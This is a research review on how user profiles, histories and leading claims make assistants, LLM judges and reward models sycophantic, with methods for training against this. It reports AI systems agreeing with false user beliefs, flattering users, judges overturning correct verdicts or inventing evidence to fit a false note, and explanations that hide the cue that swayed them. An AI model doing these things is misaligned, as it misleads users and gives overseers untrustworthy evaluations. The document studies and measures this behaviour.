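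*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports a smaller study that is closer to Best-of-N with a conditioned reward. For each of 25 participants, it generated a large pool of revisions of a GPT-4o answer and selected the one that best fitted that person's learned preferences. Some participants almost always preferred the selected revision to the original answer, while others were close to indifferent. Revision alone might have improved the answers, so a better comparison would be with a revision selected for somebody else.

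*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) tested a personalised assistant that offers help unprompted. Its 34 participants preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons. They also tended to like responses that asked before taking action. Many people would probably like that regardless of their other tastes, so the 62% may partly reflect generally better behaviour rather than personalisation.

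### Separating better tailoring from better quality

In UXBench Pro, Hong and colleagues tested the effect of giving the user's profile to the assistant and, separately, to the evaluator. Seven assistants answered 1,000 requests with and without the profile, and a generative reward model compared the answers. On 800 other pairs of answers, for which the researchers knew real users' choices, the reward model picked the answer the user had chosen 76.9% of the time without the profile and 81.9% with it. Human annotators averaged 82.7%.

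When the evaluator was not shown the profile, it preferred the answer written without the profile 62.5% of the time. When it was shown the profile, this fell to 54.8% for the same answers. Using a scrambled profile removed 57% of this 7.7-point drop, so about 4 points depended on having the right profile. The evaluator could therefore recognise some tailoring, but it still preferred the untailored answers overall.

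The assistants may have tailored their answers badly. Those that shortened their answers most when given a profile also lost most often. The evaluator preferred the tailored answer 50.2% of the time when there was no earlier conversation and 41.2% when there was one. The profiles also cover traits such as age, region and type of device, which are weak evidence of what someone wants from an answer.

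An experiment that separates tailoring from general quality needs two users who might ask the same question. The same policy writes one set of candidates. A reward model selects answer a using user A's context and answer b using user B's. Both users then rate both answers without knowing which is which:

tailoring = ½ × [(A's rating of a − A's rating of b) + (B's rating of b − B's rating of a)]

Suppose answer a is tailored to user A and answer b to user B. A rates a 80 and b 70, while B rates a 78 and b 76. The benefit of tailoring is ½ × (10 − 2) = 4 points. Answer a also scores 6 points higher on average across the two users, but this difference cancels out, as would any advantage from being longer or clearer. With ratings from A alone, researchers would attribute all 10 points to the context. Averaging over many pairs of users would reduce the noise in individual ratings. PRISM-X could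 have used a similar control by running its personalised assistant with another participant's vector.

Tailored flattery would still appear as a benefit in the experiment. If answer a endorses user A's mistaken belief and answer b endorses user B's, each user may prefer the answer selected for them. Someone other than the two users therefore has to check both answers for accuracy.

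## Sensitivity to irrelevant and leading context

If a user says she is certain that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, her certainty is leading context. It pushes a reward model towards agreement without providing evidence for the claim. A stranger's profile or an old conversation about algebra is irrelevant context, and it should not change how the model ranks responses.

Tests of irrelevant and leading context cover assistants, prompted judges and reward models, and a result for one may not hold for another. For example, an assistant might flatter a user more when it has her profile, but a reward model with the same profile might still score the flattery below a correction. Training the assistant with that reward model would then reduce the flattery.

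### Testing a reward model directly

To measure how a stated belief z affects a reward model, a developer can take one response that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it, then score both with and without the belief in the prompt x:

shift = [r(x, z, agree) − r(x, z, correct)] − [r(x, agree) − r(x, correct)]

Suppose a reward model gives the correction 2.0 and the agreeing response 0.5 when the prompt leaves out the user's belief, and 1.2 and 1.4 when the prompt includes it. The gap in favour of agreement moves from −1.5 to +0.2, a shift of 1.7 points. Adding an unrelated profile instead should produce a shift near zero. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length as the belief would show how much any extra text moves the gap.

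The experiment by Shapira and colleagues comes close to this test, but it shows only how often public reward models favour agreement once the user has taken a position. Measuring the effect of that position would also require scores for the same responses with the position removed, because some agreeing responses may score higher for other reasons, such as fluency.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared several kinds of judge on nine known biases but left out reward models. A reward model typically scores each response separately, so five of the nine tests don't apply to it, including all those that add context around the responses. One of these adds the sentence "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better", which is meaningless when the model reads one unlabelled response. The other four tests change the text of a response.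 Developers could adapt some of the five by referring to the content of an answer instead of its label, as in "most people think the answer is 3.11".

### Agreement in human preference data

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, is the most detailed recent study of agreement. It tested human preference labels, rubrics for prompted judges, and assistants, but no trained reward model. The paper counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Its grader, a prompted language model, places each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and combines this with a label for how well evidence supports the claim. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time in a check of 299 examples and about 93% in a check of 99.

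The first of three studies graded responses from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's public comparison data (HH-RLHF) and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred response had each property than the rejected one.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Agreed inappropriately | Challenged a valid claim inappropriately |
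|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +2.3 | −2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

People tended to choose the more agreeable response, but often the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When only one response in a pair agreed inappropriately, people chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

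Even a weak preference could matter if training optimises hard for it. A 55% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2. Under the formula for the ideal policy, this gap would raise inappropriate agreement from 30% to about 35% if the drift penalty β is 1, but to about 78% if β is 0.1. These figures are rough, because a real reward model would also learn what else distinguishes those responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels but didn't train a model on them.

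The preference for agreement also varied by dataset. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Higher stakes increased the preference in Chatbot Arena and reduced it in HH-RLHF. A reward model could therefore learn to score agreement differently depending on which dataset it is trained on.

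Two other graders also found that people preferred the more agreeable response on average in all three datasets. But they often disagreed about individual responses, and the share they flagged for inappropriate agreement ranged from 31% to 42%. The 2-point gaps in the table come from a single grader, so they are less certain than the overall preference for agreeable answers.

### Rubrics that reward agreement without naming it

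The second study tested whether a judge's rubric can introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with about 3,600 values that earlier researchers had observed in conversations with AI. They used a language model to find values that would lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers, then chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

The prompt Claude Opus used to write a rubric for each value didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony favours responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposing rubric, which often explicitly rewarded correcting the user.

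The researchers used each rubric to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the copy wrote eight responses, a prompted judge scored them, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. After 1,000 steps, the trained copies answered a fixed set of test messages.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement (%) |
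|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.88 |
| Neutral | 37.89 |
| Emphasises its opposite | 36.93 |

The gap between opposing rubrics averaged 2.95 points, but the increase over the neutral rubric was only about 2 points. All 20 values produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap was 1.66 points at step 500 and was still growing when training ended.

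The researchers selected these values to show the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics (such as "self-expression") increased inappropriate agreement and others (such as "clinical precision") reduced it. The study shows that training can pass a rubric's preference for agreement on to a policy, but not how often ordinary rubrics have that preference. A larger model or a stronger drift penalty might change the size of the effect.

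Personalised checklists carry the same risk when a user likes to be agreed with, so developers should read the criteria before training begins.

### A user's profile and inappropriate agreement

The third study gave assistants different context before the same user message. The messages come from SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages that a language model wrote for 953 synthetic personas. In one, a high school student has built a college essay around an unsupported statistic about student housing and mental health. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether the approach is on the right track.

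Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 assistants, which agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average when given no added context. The table shows how context changed that rate.

| Context before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the persona the message was written for | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
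| Long conversation with persona content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matched profile, then the maths, science and coding conversation | +2.42 |
| Matched profile, then a conversation from the same persona | +3.53 |

The matched profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every assistant, but the size of the increase varied widely. It was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, which almost never agreed inappropriately, and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The average for persona conversations combines effects in opposite directions. A conversation from the matching persona raised the rate for GPT-4o Mini but lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4.

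The mismatched profile makes it unlikely that assistants agree more just because a profile is present, and the technical conversation makes it unlikely that they agree more just because the context is longer. Every condition used the same messages, so differences in their difficulty can't explain the results either.

The controls don't show which part of the matched profile has the effect. The researchers wrote each message to suit its persona, so the matched profile also fits the message's topic. A fairer control would be the profile of another student applying to college, similar to the matched records that Liu and colleagues used.

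The test messages also contain no valid claims, so the study can't show whether a profile makes an assistant more agreeable in general, including when the user is right, or specifically weakens its resistance to errors. Some of the claims are about the user's own life or abilities, and a profile might contain facts that make them more plausible. Because the researchers labelled the claims in advance, the grader could count some reasonable agreement as inappropriate.

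Synthetic personas express their preferences more clearly and consistently than real people, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their results probably overstate the effect in ordinary use.

### Real interaction histories

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 US college students sent a chatbot their everyday requests, an average of 90 each. The researchers then compared several assistants' answers without context to their answers when the input included a student's conversation or a memory profile based on it.

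They measured two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery. They tested it with personal advice, adapting an earlier method in which people on Reddit describe a conflict and a prompted judge checks whether the assistant says the poster did anything wrong. Perspective sycophancy is explaining a topic from the user's point of view. The students rated this themselves by reading political explanations.

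Memory profiles increased agreement sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement sycophancy didn't change significantly with a profile, but it rose by 25% with the students' conversations and 15% with synthetic ones. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the students' conversations or their profiles.

The effect of the profiles seems to conflict with SycoDrift, where the wrong person's profile made little difference. A student's profile would usually be irrelevant to a stranger's conflict on Reddit, yet it increased agreement for three of the five assistants. This may be because the profiles came from real conversations and conveyed a friendly relationship. The results may also differ because the two studies measured different things. It may be easier to stop an assistant from blaming someone for their part in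 a quarrel than to make it endorse a false statistic.

Perspective sycophancy increased only when the assistant could infer the student's political views from the history. GPT-4.1 Mini described those views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Perspective sycophancy was about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale for these students than for the others. This makes sense because mirroring a student's opinions, unlike praising the student, requires the assistant to detect those opinions first.

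### False verdicts given to judges with tools

Leading context can also come from developers, who often give a judge the result of an earlier check, such as a reviewer's note or a label from a cheaper model. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how prompted judges respond when such a note is wrong. The judges evaluated AI agents' work on databases, files, software and web research. The judges could run code and inspect the results, so they didn't have to rely on the note.

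Each judge first evaluated a task three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then evaluated the task three more times with a note that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note was therefore false when the majority verdict was correct and true when it was wrong. The table combines about 980 tasks for each judge.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned (%) | Wrong verdicts corrected (%) | Accuracy without → with the note (%) |
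|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38 | 65 | 76.3 → 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 | 42 | 70.5 → 62.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 46 | 72.1 → 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 33 | 74.7 → 75.1 |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Sonnet's judgments changed least, but it had produced the work in two of the five datasets, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own output there.

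All four judges were more likely to abandon a wrong verdict than a correct one, so they didn't defer blindly. The evidence they collected partly protected them from a false note. They may also have been less certain about the tasks they had got wrong.

In one case, a judge without the note confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database. With the note, the judge made the same checks and acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but marked the agent as failing because the expert had said it had failed. A panel of language models attributed 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's to this kind of deference. The other two judges more often stopped checking early or invented evidence to support the note.

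### Source, certainty and position

Brown and colleagues then varied the wording of the note, using only Sonnet 4.6. They gave it failed tasks and a list of possible errors, and asked which errors had occurred. The effect of a note is the share of the remaining errors on the list that it led the judge to report:

effect = (errors reported with the note − errors reported without it) / (errors on the list − errors reported without it)

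If Sonnet reported two of nine errors without a note and six with one, the effect would be 4/7, or 57%. The table shows the average effect of notes that asserted the errors were present.

| Source named in the note | Effect (%) | Certainty of the note | Effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 79.8 | "Definitely" | 62.4 |
| Reviewer | 68.5 | "Likely" | 40.9 |
| None | 61.9 | "Appearing to" | 35.3 |
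| Automated checker | 53.5 | "Possibly" | 21.9 |
| Earlier LLM judge | 38.1 | | |

In Brown and colleagues' tests, the claim itself mattered more than the authority behind it, since a note with no source still had an effect of 61.9%. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a neutral placebo note of the same length. Notes that asked the judge to check for the errors had an effect of 22–24%, compared with 46–65% for notes in the same format that asserted the errors were there.

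These percentages measure influence, not error rates. All the tasks had failed, and the researchers had no independent record of which errors occurred, so some of the additional reports may have been correct.

The note had the most influence in the system prompt or a final user message, and roughly half as much partway through the record of the agent's work. Judges may treat the beginning and end of their input as instructions and the middle as material to evaluate. This suggests testing a context-conditioned reward model with the same user claim placed in turn in the profile, the history and the latest message.

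Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts, averaged across judges and datasets. Telling Sonnet not to trust earlier reviews reduced the harmful changes caused by the expert's note from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

The explanation in the database example made clear that the judge was deferring to the expert, but judges' explanations often give no such sign. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six prompted judges to choose between two texts and explain why. The researchers attached a false label to each text, then swapped the labels. For example, one text was labeled as being from 2025 and the other as being from 1950.

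When GPT-4o compared explanations of factual topics, it chose the first text 30 percentage points more often if that text had the newer date rather than the older one, but its reasons never mentioned the date. When Claude 3 Haiku compared pieces of creative writing, swapping the dates changed its choices by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. Labels that attributed a text to a human, a language model or an unknown source generally had smaller effects, and the judges almost never mentioned them.

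Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B were exceptions on factual topics, where 46% and 57% of their explanations mentioned the date. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so acknowledging a cue didn't stop it from influencing them. On creative writing, none of Gemma's explanations mentioned the date, and only 5% of Qwen's did.

All six are older models, and each comparison used only 100 pairs of texts. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reported an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also didn't mention the labels. So even if a generative reward model's written judgment doesn't mention a user's belief, developers can't rule out that the belief influenced it. Removing the belief and running the model again is a better test.

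### Newer judges

Judges released in 2026 seem to resist some of these cues better. Lukassen and colleagues tested two older judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), five recent ones (including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5), and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on a repeat run.

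The recent language-model judges hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, but all eight decision models changed theirs. The decision models were also more biased overall. Each was biased in three to eight of twelve tests, and several favoured an answer because most people supposedly preferred it or a famous model supposedly wrote it.

Of the models compared, these decision models are the closest to scalar reward models. Most are language models whose text output is replaced by a component that scores options. At least two share a base model, Qwen3.8-27B, with one of the language-model judges. However, the decision models read both answers together, while a scalar reward model usually reads one at a time, so the order of the answers couldn't bias it.

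Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But both answers in each pair were meant to be correct, and the better one was mainly clearer and more coherent. An angry explanation of a maths problem may be worse than a calm one that is slightly less clear, so some of the changed verdicts might be reasonable.

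Most of the cues mainly changed the decision models' verdicts in cases that were already uncertain. If the same holds for reward models, leading context would do the most damage when two responses have similar scores. Best-of-N would be particularly vulnerable because the highest-scoring candidates often have similar scores.

### Reasons and bare verdicts

Context gives a reason to prefer one response over another when it includes a fact that makes that response better. For example, "My son is allergic to nuts" is a reason to prefer a fruit salad to a walnut cake. A statement like "My last assistant said the walnut cake was the better answer" reports a judgment without giving a reason for it.

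A verdict can still be evidence if it comes from a reliable source. Suppose a judge is 76% sure that an agent succeeded, and an independent expert who is right 80% of the time says it failed. The odds of success fall from about 3.2:1 to 0.8:1, so the judge should consider failure slightly more likely than success. If the judge has inspected all 200 records and is 99% sure, the same opinion should leave it 96% sure. The judge in the database example had already checked the work itself, so it was wrong to defer, but giving the expert's opinion some weight would have been reasonable if it hadn't checked.

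A reward model usually can't tell whether a claimed expert exists or how often they are right. A developer can make an earlier review more useful by including its reasons. For example, "the expert says that 12 email addresses are missing" gives the judge a specific claim to check, while "the expert says the migration failed" relies on the judge's trust. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the corrected verdicts came from a check that the judge had skipped the first time.

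A user's mistaken belief can also be a reason to prefer one correct answer over another, though not to prefer a false one. In the earlier example about the seasons, a good answer to someone who blames the Earth's distance from the Sun might point out that the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons. That explanation would be less useful to someone who had never held the belief.

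## Whether a model can follow relevant context and resist leading context

A reward model has to use some of what a user says and resist the rest. Training can remove deference to users while keeping the ability to follow evidence if the two are separate abilities. If they share a mechanism, a model that learns to resist unsupported claims may also learn to ignore good corrections. Most experiments on this question tested assistants, and only a few involved reward models.

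### Two properties and four conditions

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) defines following relevant context and resisting leading context as separate abilities. The definitions use a question Q and two passages of evidence, C and C′, that support opposite answers. P is an unsupported assertion from the user, such as "As an expert, I believe...", and π is the policy's probability of writing each answer.

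- Pressure independence: π(answer | P, C, Q) = π(answer | C, Q), so the assertion changes nothing.
- Evidence responsiveness: π(answer | P, C, Q) ≠ π(answer | P, C′, Q), so different evidence leads to different answers.

By this account, a user who explains how the body processes a drug is supplying evidence, while one who says only "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure. A policy needs to respond to evidence as well as be independent of pressure, because one that never changed its answer would be pressure-independent. The two properties together still aren't quite enough, since a policy that always contradicted the evidence would satisfy both definitions.

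The same comparison works for a reward model. Suppose a user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the input includes a page from the museum's website. One response says that it's open and the other says that it's closed. The table shows invented score gaps, calculated as the score for "open" minus the score for "closed".

| Evidence | User makes no claim | User says, "I'm an expert, and it's closed" |
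|---|---|---|
| Page says open | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Page says closed | −1.8 | −3.3 |

When the evidence reverses, the gap correctly falls from +2.0 to −1.8. When the user claims authority, it falls from +2.0 to +0.5, although she has given no reason to doubt the website. "Open" still ranks first, so a test that counted only reversed rankings would miss the change. But the predicted preference for "open" drops from 88% to 62%, and a "closed" response that gained 0.6 points for better tone would now score higher.

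### A reward with five parts

Mohsin and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model's single score can't distinguish giving in to a user from correctly following strong evidence, because both can produce the same agreement. They instead trained policies with a five-term reward that doesn't use a trained reward model. To compare each response y with a baseline b, an answer written from the same evidence without any pressure, they use a small language model that estimates the probability that one text implies or contradicts another.

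| Term | Calculation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − P(b contradicts y) | Stop pressure from changing the answer |
| Context fidelity | P(b implies y) | Keep the answer in line with the evidence |
| Position consistency | P(b implies y) − P(b contradicts y), only when the evidence opposes the user | Prevent vague answers that take no side |
| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | 1 if y hedges, plus P(user's opinion implies y) | Discourage hedging and flattery |
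| Factual correctness | P(b implies y), only for maths and physics | Keep factual answers accurate |

The context fidelity and factual correctness terms have the same formula, so on maths and physics questions the correctness term only gives fidelity more weight. The correctness term would also reward a false answer if the supplied passage supported it. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user and agreeing is correct.

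The training data consist of 800 groups of prompts, divided equally between maths, physics, opinion and political science. One group is about whether governments should adopt a universal basic income. The user always supports the policy, speaking as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. Each prompt also includes either a passage about a Finnish pilot in which recipients worked as much as a control group, or one that gives an estimated cost of $3 trillion a year. This makes six prompts, and the evidence contradicts the user in the three that include the cost estimate.

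The researchers first fine-tuned each policy on the baseline answers, then trained it with GRPO, which compared four responses to each pressured prompt. In an early version, the policy drifted towards very short, evasive answers. These all scored about the same, which left GRPO with no differences to learn from, so the researchers gave no reward to answers under 60 words.

The five terms still add up to one number. The reward can distinguish deferring to pressure from responding to evidence because it has a matching answer written without pressure. A reward model trained for a deployed assistant wouldn't have that answer and would have to learn the distinction from examples.

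### What the training changed

The paper's easiest measure to interpret is the share of pressured answers that don't clearly contradict the baseline for the same evidence, although a vague answer would also pass. Across seven models, this share was already high before training, which raised it from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. The hardest condition is when the evidence contradicts the user, because the policy has to follow the evidence and resist the user's pressure. For Llama 3.1 8B on opinion questions, the share in that condition was 89.7% before training, fell to 77.1% after fine-tuning on the baselines alone, and reached 95.8% after GRPO.

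The measures meant to test directly whether a model responds to evidence are hard to interpret. The main text treats a high context-faithfulness score as good, and Llama 3.1's rose from 0.09 to 0.18 on factual questions. But in a check using artificial answers, those that always agreed with the user scored 0.75, and those that ignored pressure completely scored 0.001. An appendix accordingly says that a higher score means less sensitivity to context, which would mean that Llama 3.1 got worse.

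Mohsin and colleagues also removed the reward terms one at a time. Removing the pressure-resistance term raised measured drift under pressure from 0.03 to 0.15, and removing the agreement penalty raised measured generic agreement from 0 to 0.29. Each removal mainly worsened the corresponding measure, which the researchers take as evidence that the terms control independent behaviours. But the measures use the same kind of entailment model as the rewards, and often nearly the same formula, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors could produce the same pattern.

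Tests on other kinds of pressure are more convincing. On SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark, five models accepted wrong answers suggested by the user less often after training, with drops of 16 to 17 percentage points. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, although its training had included no such prompts. Training didn't help when the pressure came from a user's emotional investment in an opinion. These SycophancyEval tests give credit only for resistance, so they don't show whether the trained models would still accept a good correction.

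### Deference as a form of updating

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue instead that deferring to a user's false belief is a failure of a useful general process by which a model revises its answers as new information arrives. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. They then added a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it.

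Unsupported claims swayed models more when they came from the user than from an unnamed third party, but claims attributed to experts or textbooks swayed them far more than either. Models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which suggests that seeking approval isn't the main cause of this deference.

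To find out whether resisting users also makes models reject correct claims, the researchers added questions that the models had got wrong, with claims that pointed to the correct answer. Opus 5, which was harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, was also harder to correct. It adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a credible source's position 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

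Attempts to reduce a model's sycophancy also made that model less likely to follow reliable sources. This happened both with system prompts that warned against agreeing with the user and with adjustments to the internal activations of open models. The drops in sycophancy and in following reliable sources correlated at 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for two open ones.

The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism in the open models. In each model, they set 1,000 weights to zero, choosing ones that supported deference to users but were not among the most important for ordinary questions and instructions. The table shows how far a claim moved the model towards the answer the claim supported, in log odds, before and after this change.

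| Model | User endorses a wrong answer | Reliable source endorses the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 → 3.63 (−35%) | 6.14 → 2.86 (−53%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.37 → 9.42 (−42%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (−25%) |

Useful updating fell more than harmful deference in Llama, but less in Qwen. Both models performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks, so general damage probably doesn't explain the losses.

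The overlap is only partial. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original selection, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The behaviours the procedure tried to protect also included no examples of useful updating, so adding some might have reduced the damage. None of the paper's interventions clearly separated the two behaviours, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad call separating them an open goal.

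Part of the conflict with Mohsin and colleagues comes from how the two papers classify a bare verdict, such as "A professor says the answer is B". Shapira, Cheng and Orgad consider it useful to accept such a verdict when the source is credible and the answer is right. In the reward-decomposition experiments, a user who claims to be a Nobel laureate should have no influence. A model that followed passages that report findings but ignored every bare verdict would do well in those experiments, but would appear to update too little in the tests of updating. Developers therefore have to decide how much weight to give a credible but unexplained verdict before they label training data.

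### Training on resistance and acceptance together

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested what happens when training rewards assistants for both following relevant context and resisting leading context. They had two language models debate trivia questions and generated alternative replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it was correct and led to more correct answers later in the debate. They used pairs of replies with different scores as training data for direct preference optimisation, with equal numbers of examples that called for resistance and acceptance.

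The table shows how often Llama 3.1 models kept a correct answer when challenged, then how often they accepted a correction.

| Training | 8 billion parameters (%) | 70 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 / 59.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 |
| Acceptance only | 27.6 / 57.4 | 41.7 / 66.2 |
| Resistance only | 54.7 / 19.4 | 50.7 / 13.7 |
| Both | 61.7 / 60.2 | 80.4 / 68.7 |

Training only for resistance made both models reject most corrections, as we would expect if resisting misinformation and accepting corrections shared a mechanism. Training on examples of both improved resistance without this side effect, so the two abilities can be at least partly separated. The test questions came from the same process as the training data, but the trained models also resisted misinformation better on other datasets.

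Averaging the two halves of the test can hide the trade-off between them. Resistance-only training raised the rate at which a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model kept correct answers from 25.3% to 64.7%, but lowered the rate at which it accepted corrections from 65.6% to 22.4%. The model's average changed little, from 45.4% to 43.6%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what led the 8B model trained on both to change or keep its answer. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers predicted its decision about 96% of the time, while how confident each speaker sounded had no significant effect. Comparing the answers' plausibility works for trivia that the model partly knows, but it wouldn't help with the museum's new opening hours, where the model has to rely on the evidence it receives.

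Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a similar mixture, in which the preferred replies refute misleading appeals and accept corrective ones. Before this training, three rounds of persuasion on knowledge questions led the model to correct 98.7% of its wrong answers and abandon 96.7% of its right ones. Training on the mixture raised its accuracy on safety questions after misleading persuasion from 4.2% to 76.5%. The researchers report that the mixture also improved the model's response to corrections, which training for resistance alone did not.

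In both experiments, the model was supposed to accept true claims and reject false ones, so a false claim with good evidence would receive the same label as a false claim with none. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad would instead judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, since the model can't use the answer key.

### Training data for a reward model

For a reward model, these results favour mixing pairs in which the ranking must reverse with pairs in which it must not. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* comes close to this with a method called Crome, which adds the ranked pairs and ties described earlier. The loss for each tie is

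−½ × [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

Crome's loss on a tied pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points, so training pulls the scores together. A scalar model built on Gemma 2 9B scored 85.5% on RewardBench with Crome, up from 79.1% with ordinary training. Every version of the method that included ties did better than the version without them. But Crome varies only the responses and the question, and doesn't test evidence that reverses or users who apply pressure.

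Ties also teach the wrong lesson about pressure. When the museum's page says that it's open, the gap should stay at +2.0 after the user claims otherwise, and a tie would pull it to 0. A developer could instead label all four conditions by the evidence and penalise any change that the user's claim causes:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss in all four conditions + λ × Σ (gap with the claim − gap without it)²

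In the top row of the museum table, the change from +2.0 to +0.5 adds 2.25λ to the loss. The penalty enforces counterfactual invariance, as Wang and colleagues define it, only for the unsupported claim. The labels still require the ranking to reverse with the evidence. Pitis and colleagues also trained CARM on a mix of preference reversals and vague contexts, but the vague contexts didn't push towards a wrong verdict.

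The training data should vary where the evidence and the pressure come from. In the experiments by Mohsin and colleagues, the evidence always comes from a separate passage and the pressure always comes from the user, so a reward model trained on the same prompts could do well by ignoring users. In some examples, the user should supply the evidence, perhaps by quoting a notice on the museum's door, and in others the passage should contain an unsupported claim.

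Following relevant context and resisting leading context also need separate scores. The label-swapping test in *Using Context Is Not Enough* is a template for scoring whether a model reverses its preference when it should. The test checks that each swap implies the opposite preference, and counts changed predictions only among cases the model first got right. To test invariance, *DynaCF* (2026) edits only the surface of the preferred response, such as its formatting or tone, then measures how much the score gap between the responses changes and whether their ranking flips. A developer could make the same measurements after adding a user's claim to the context.

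Training several reward models with different values of λ would test the dispute directly. If resisting pressure and following evidence depend on the same mechanism, the reversal score should fall as λ rises. If the score stays level while the user's claim loses its influence, the reward model can learn to resist pressure and still follow evidence.
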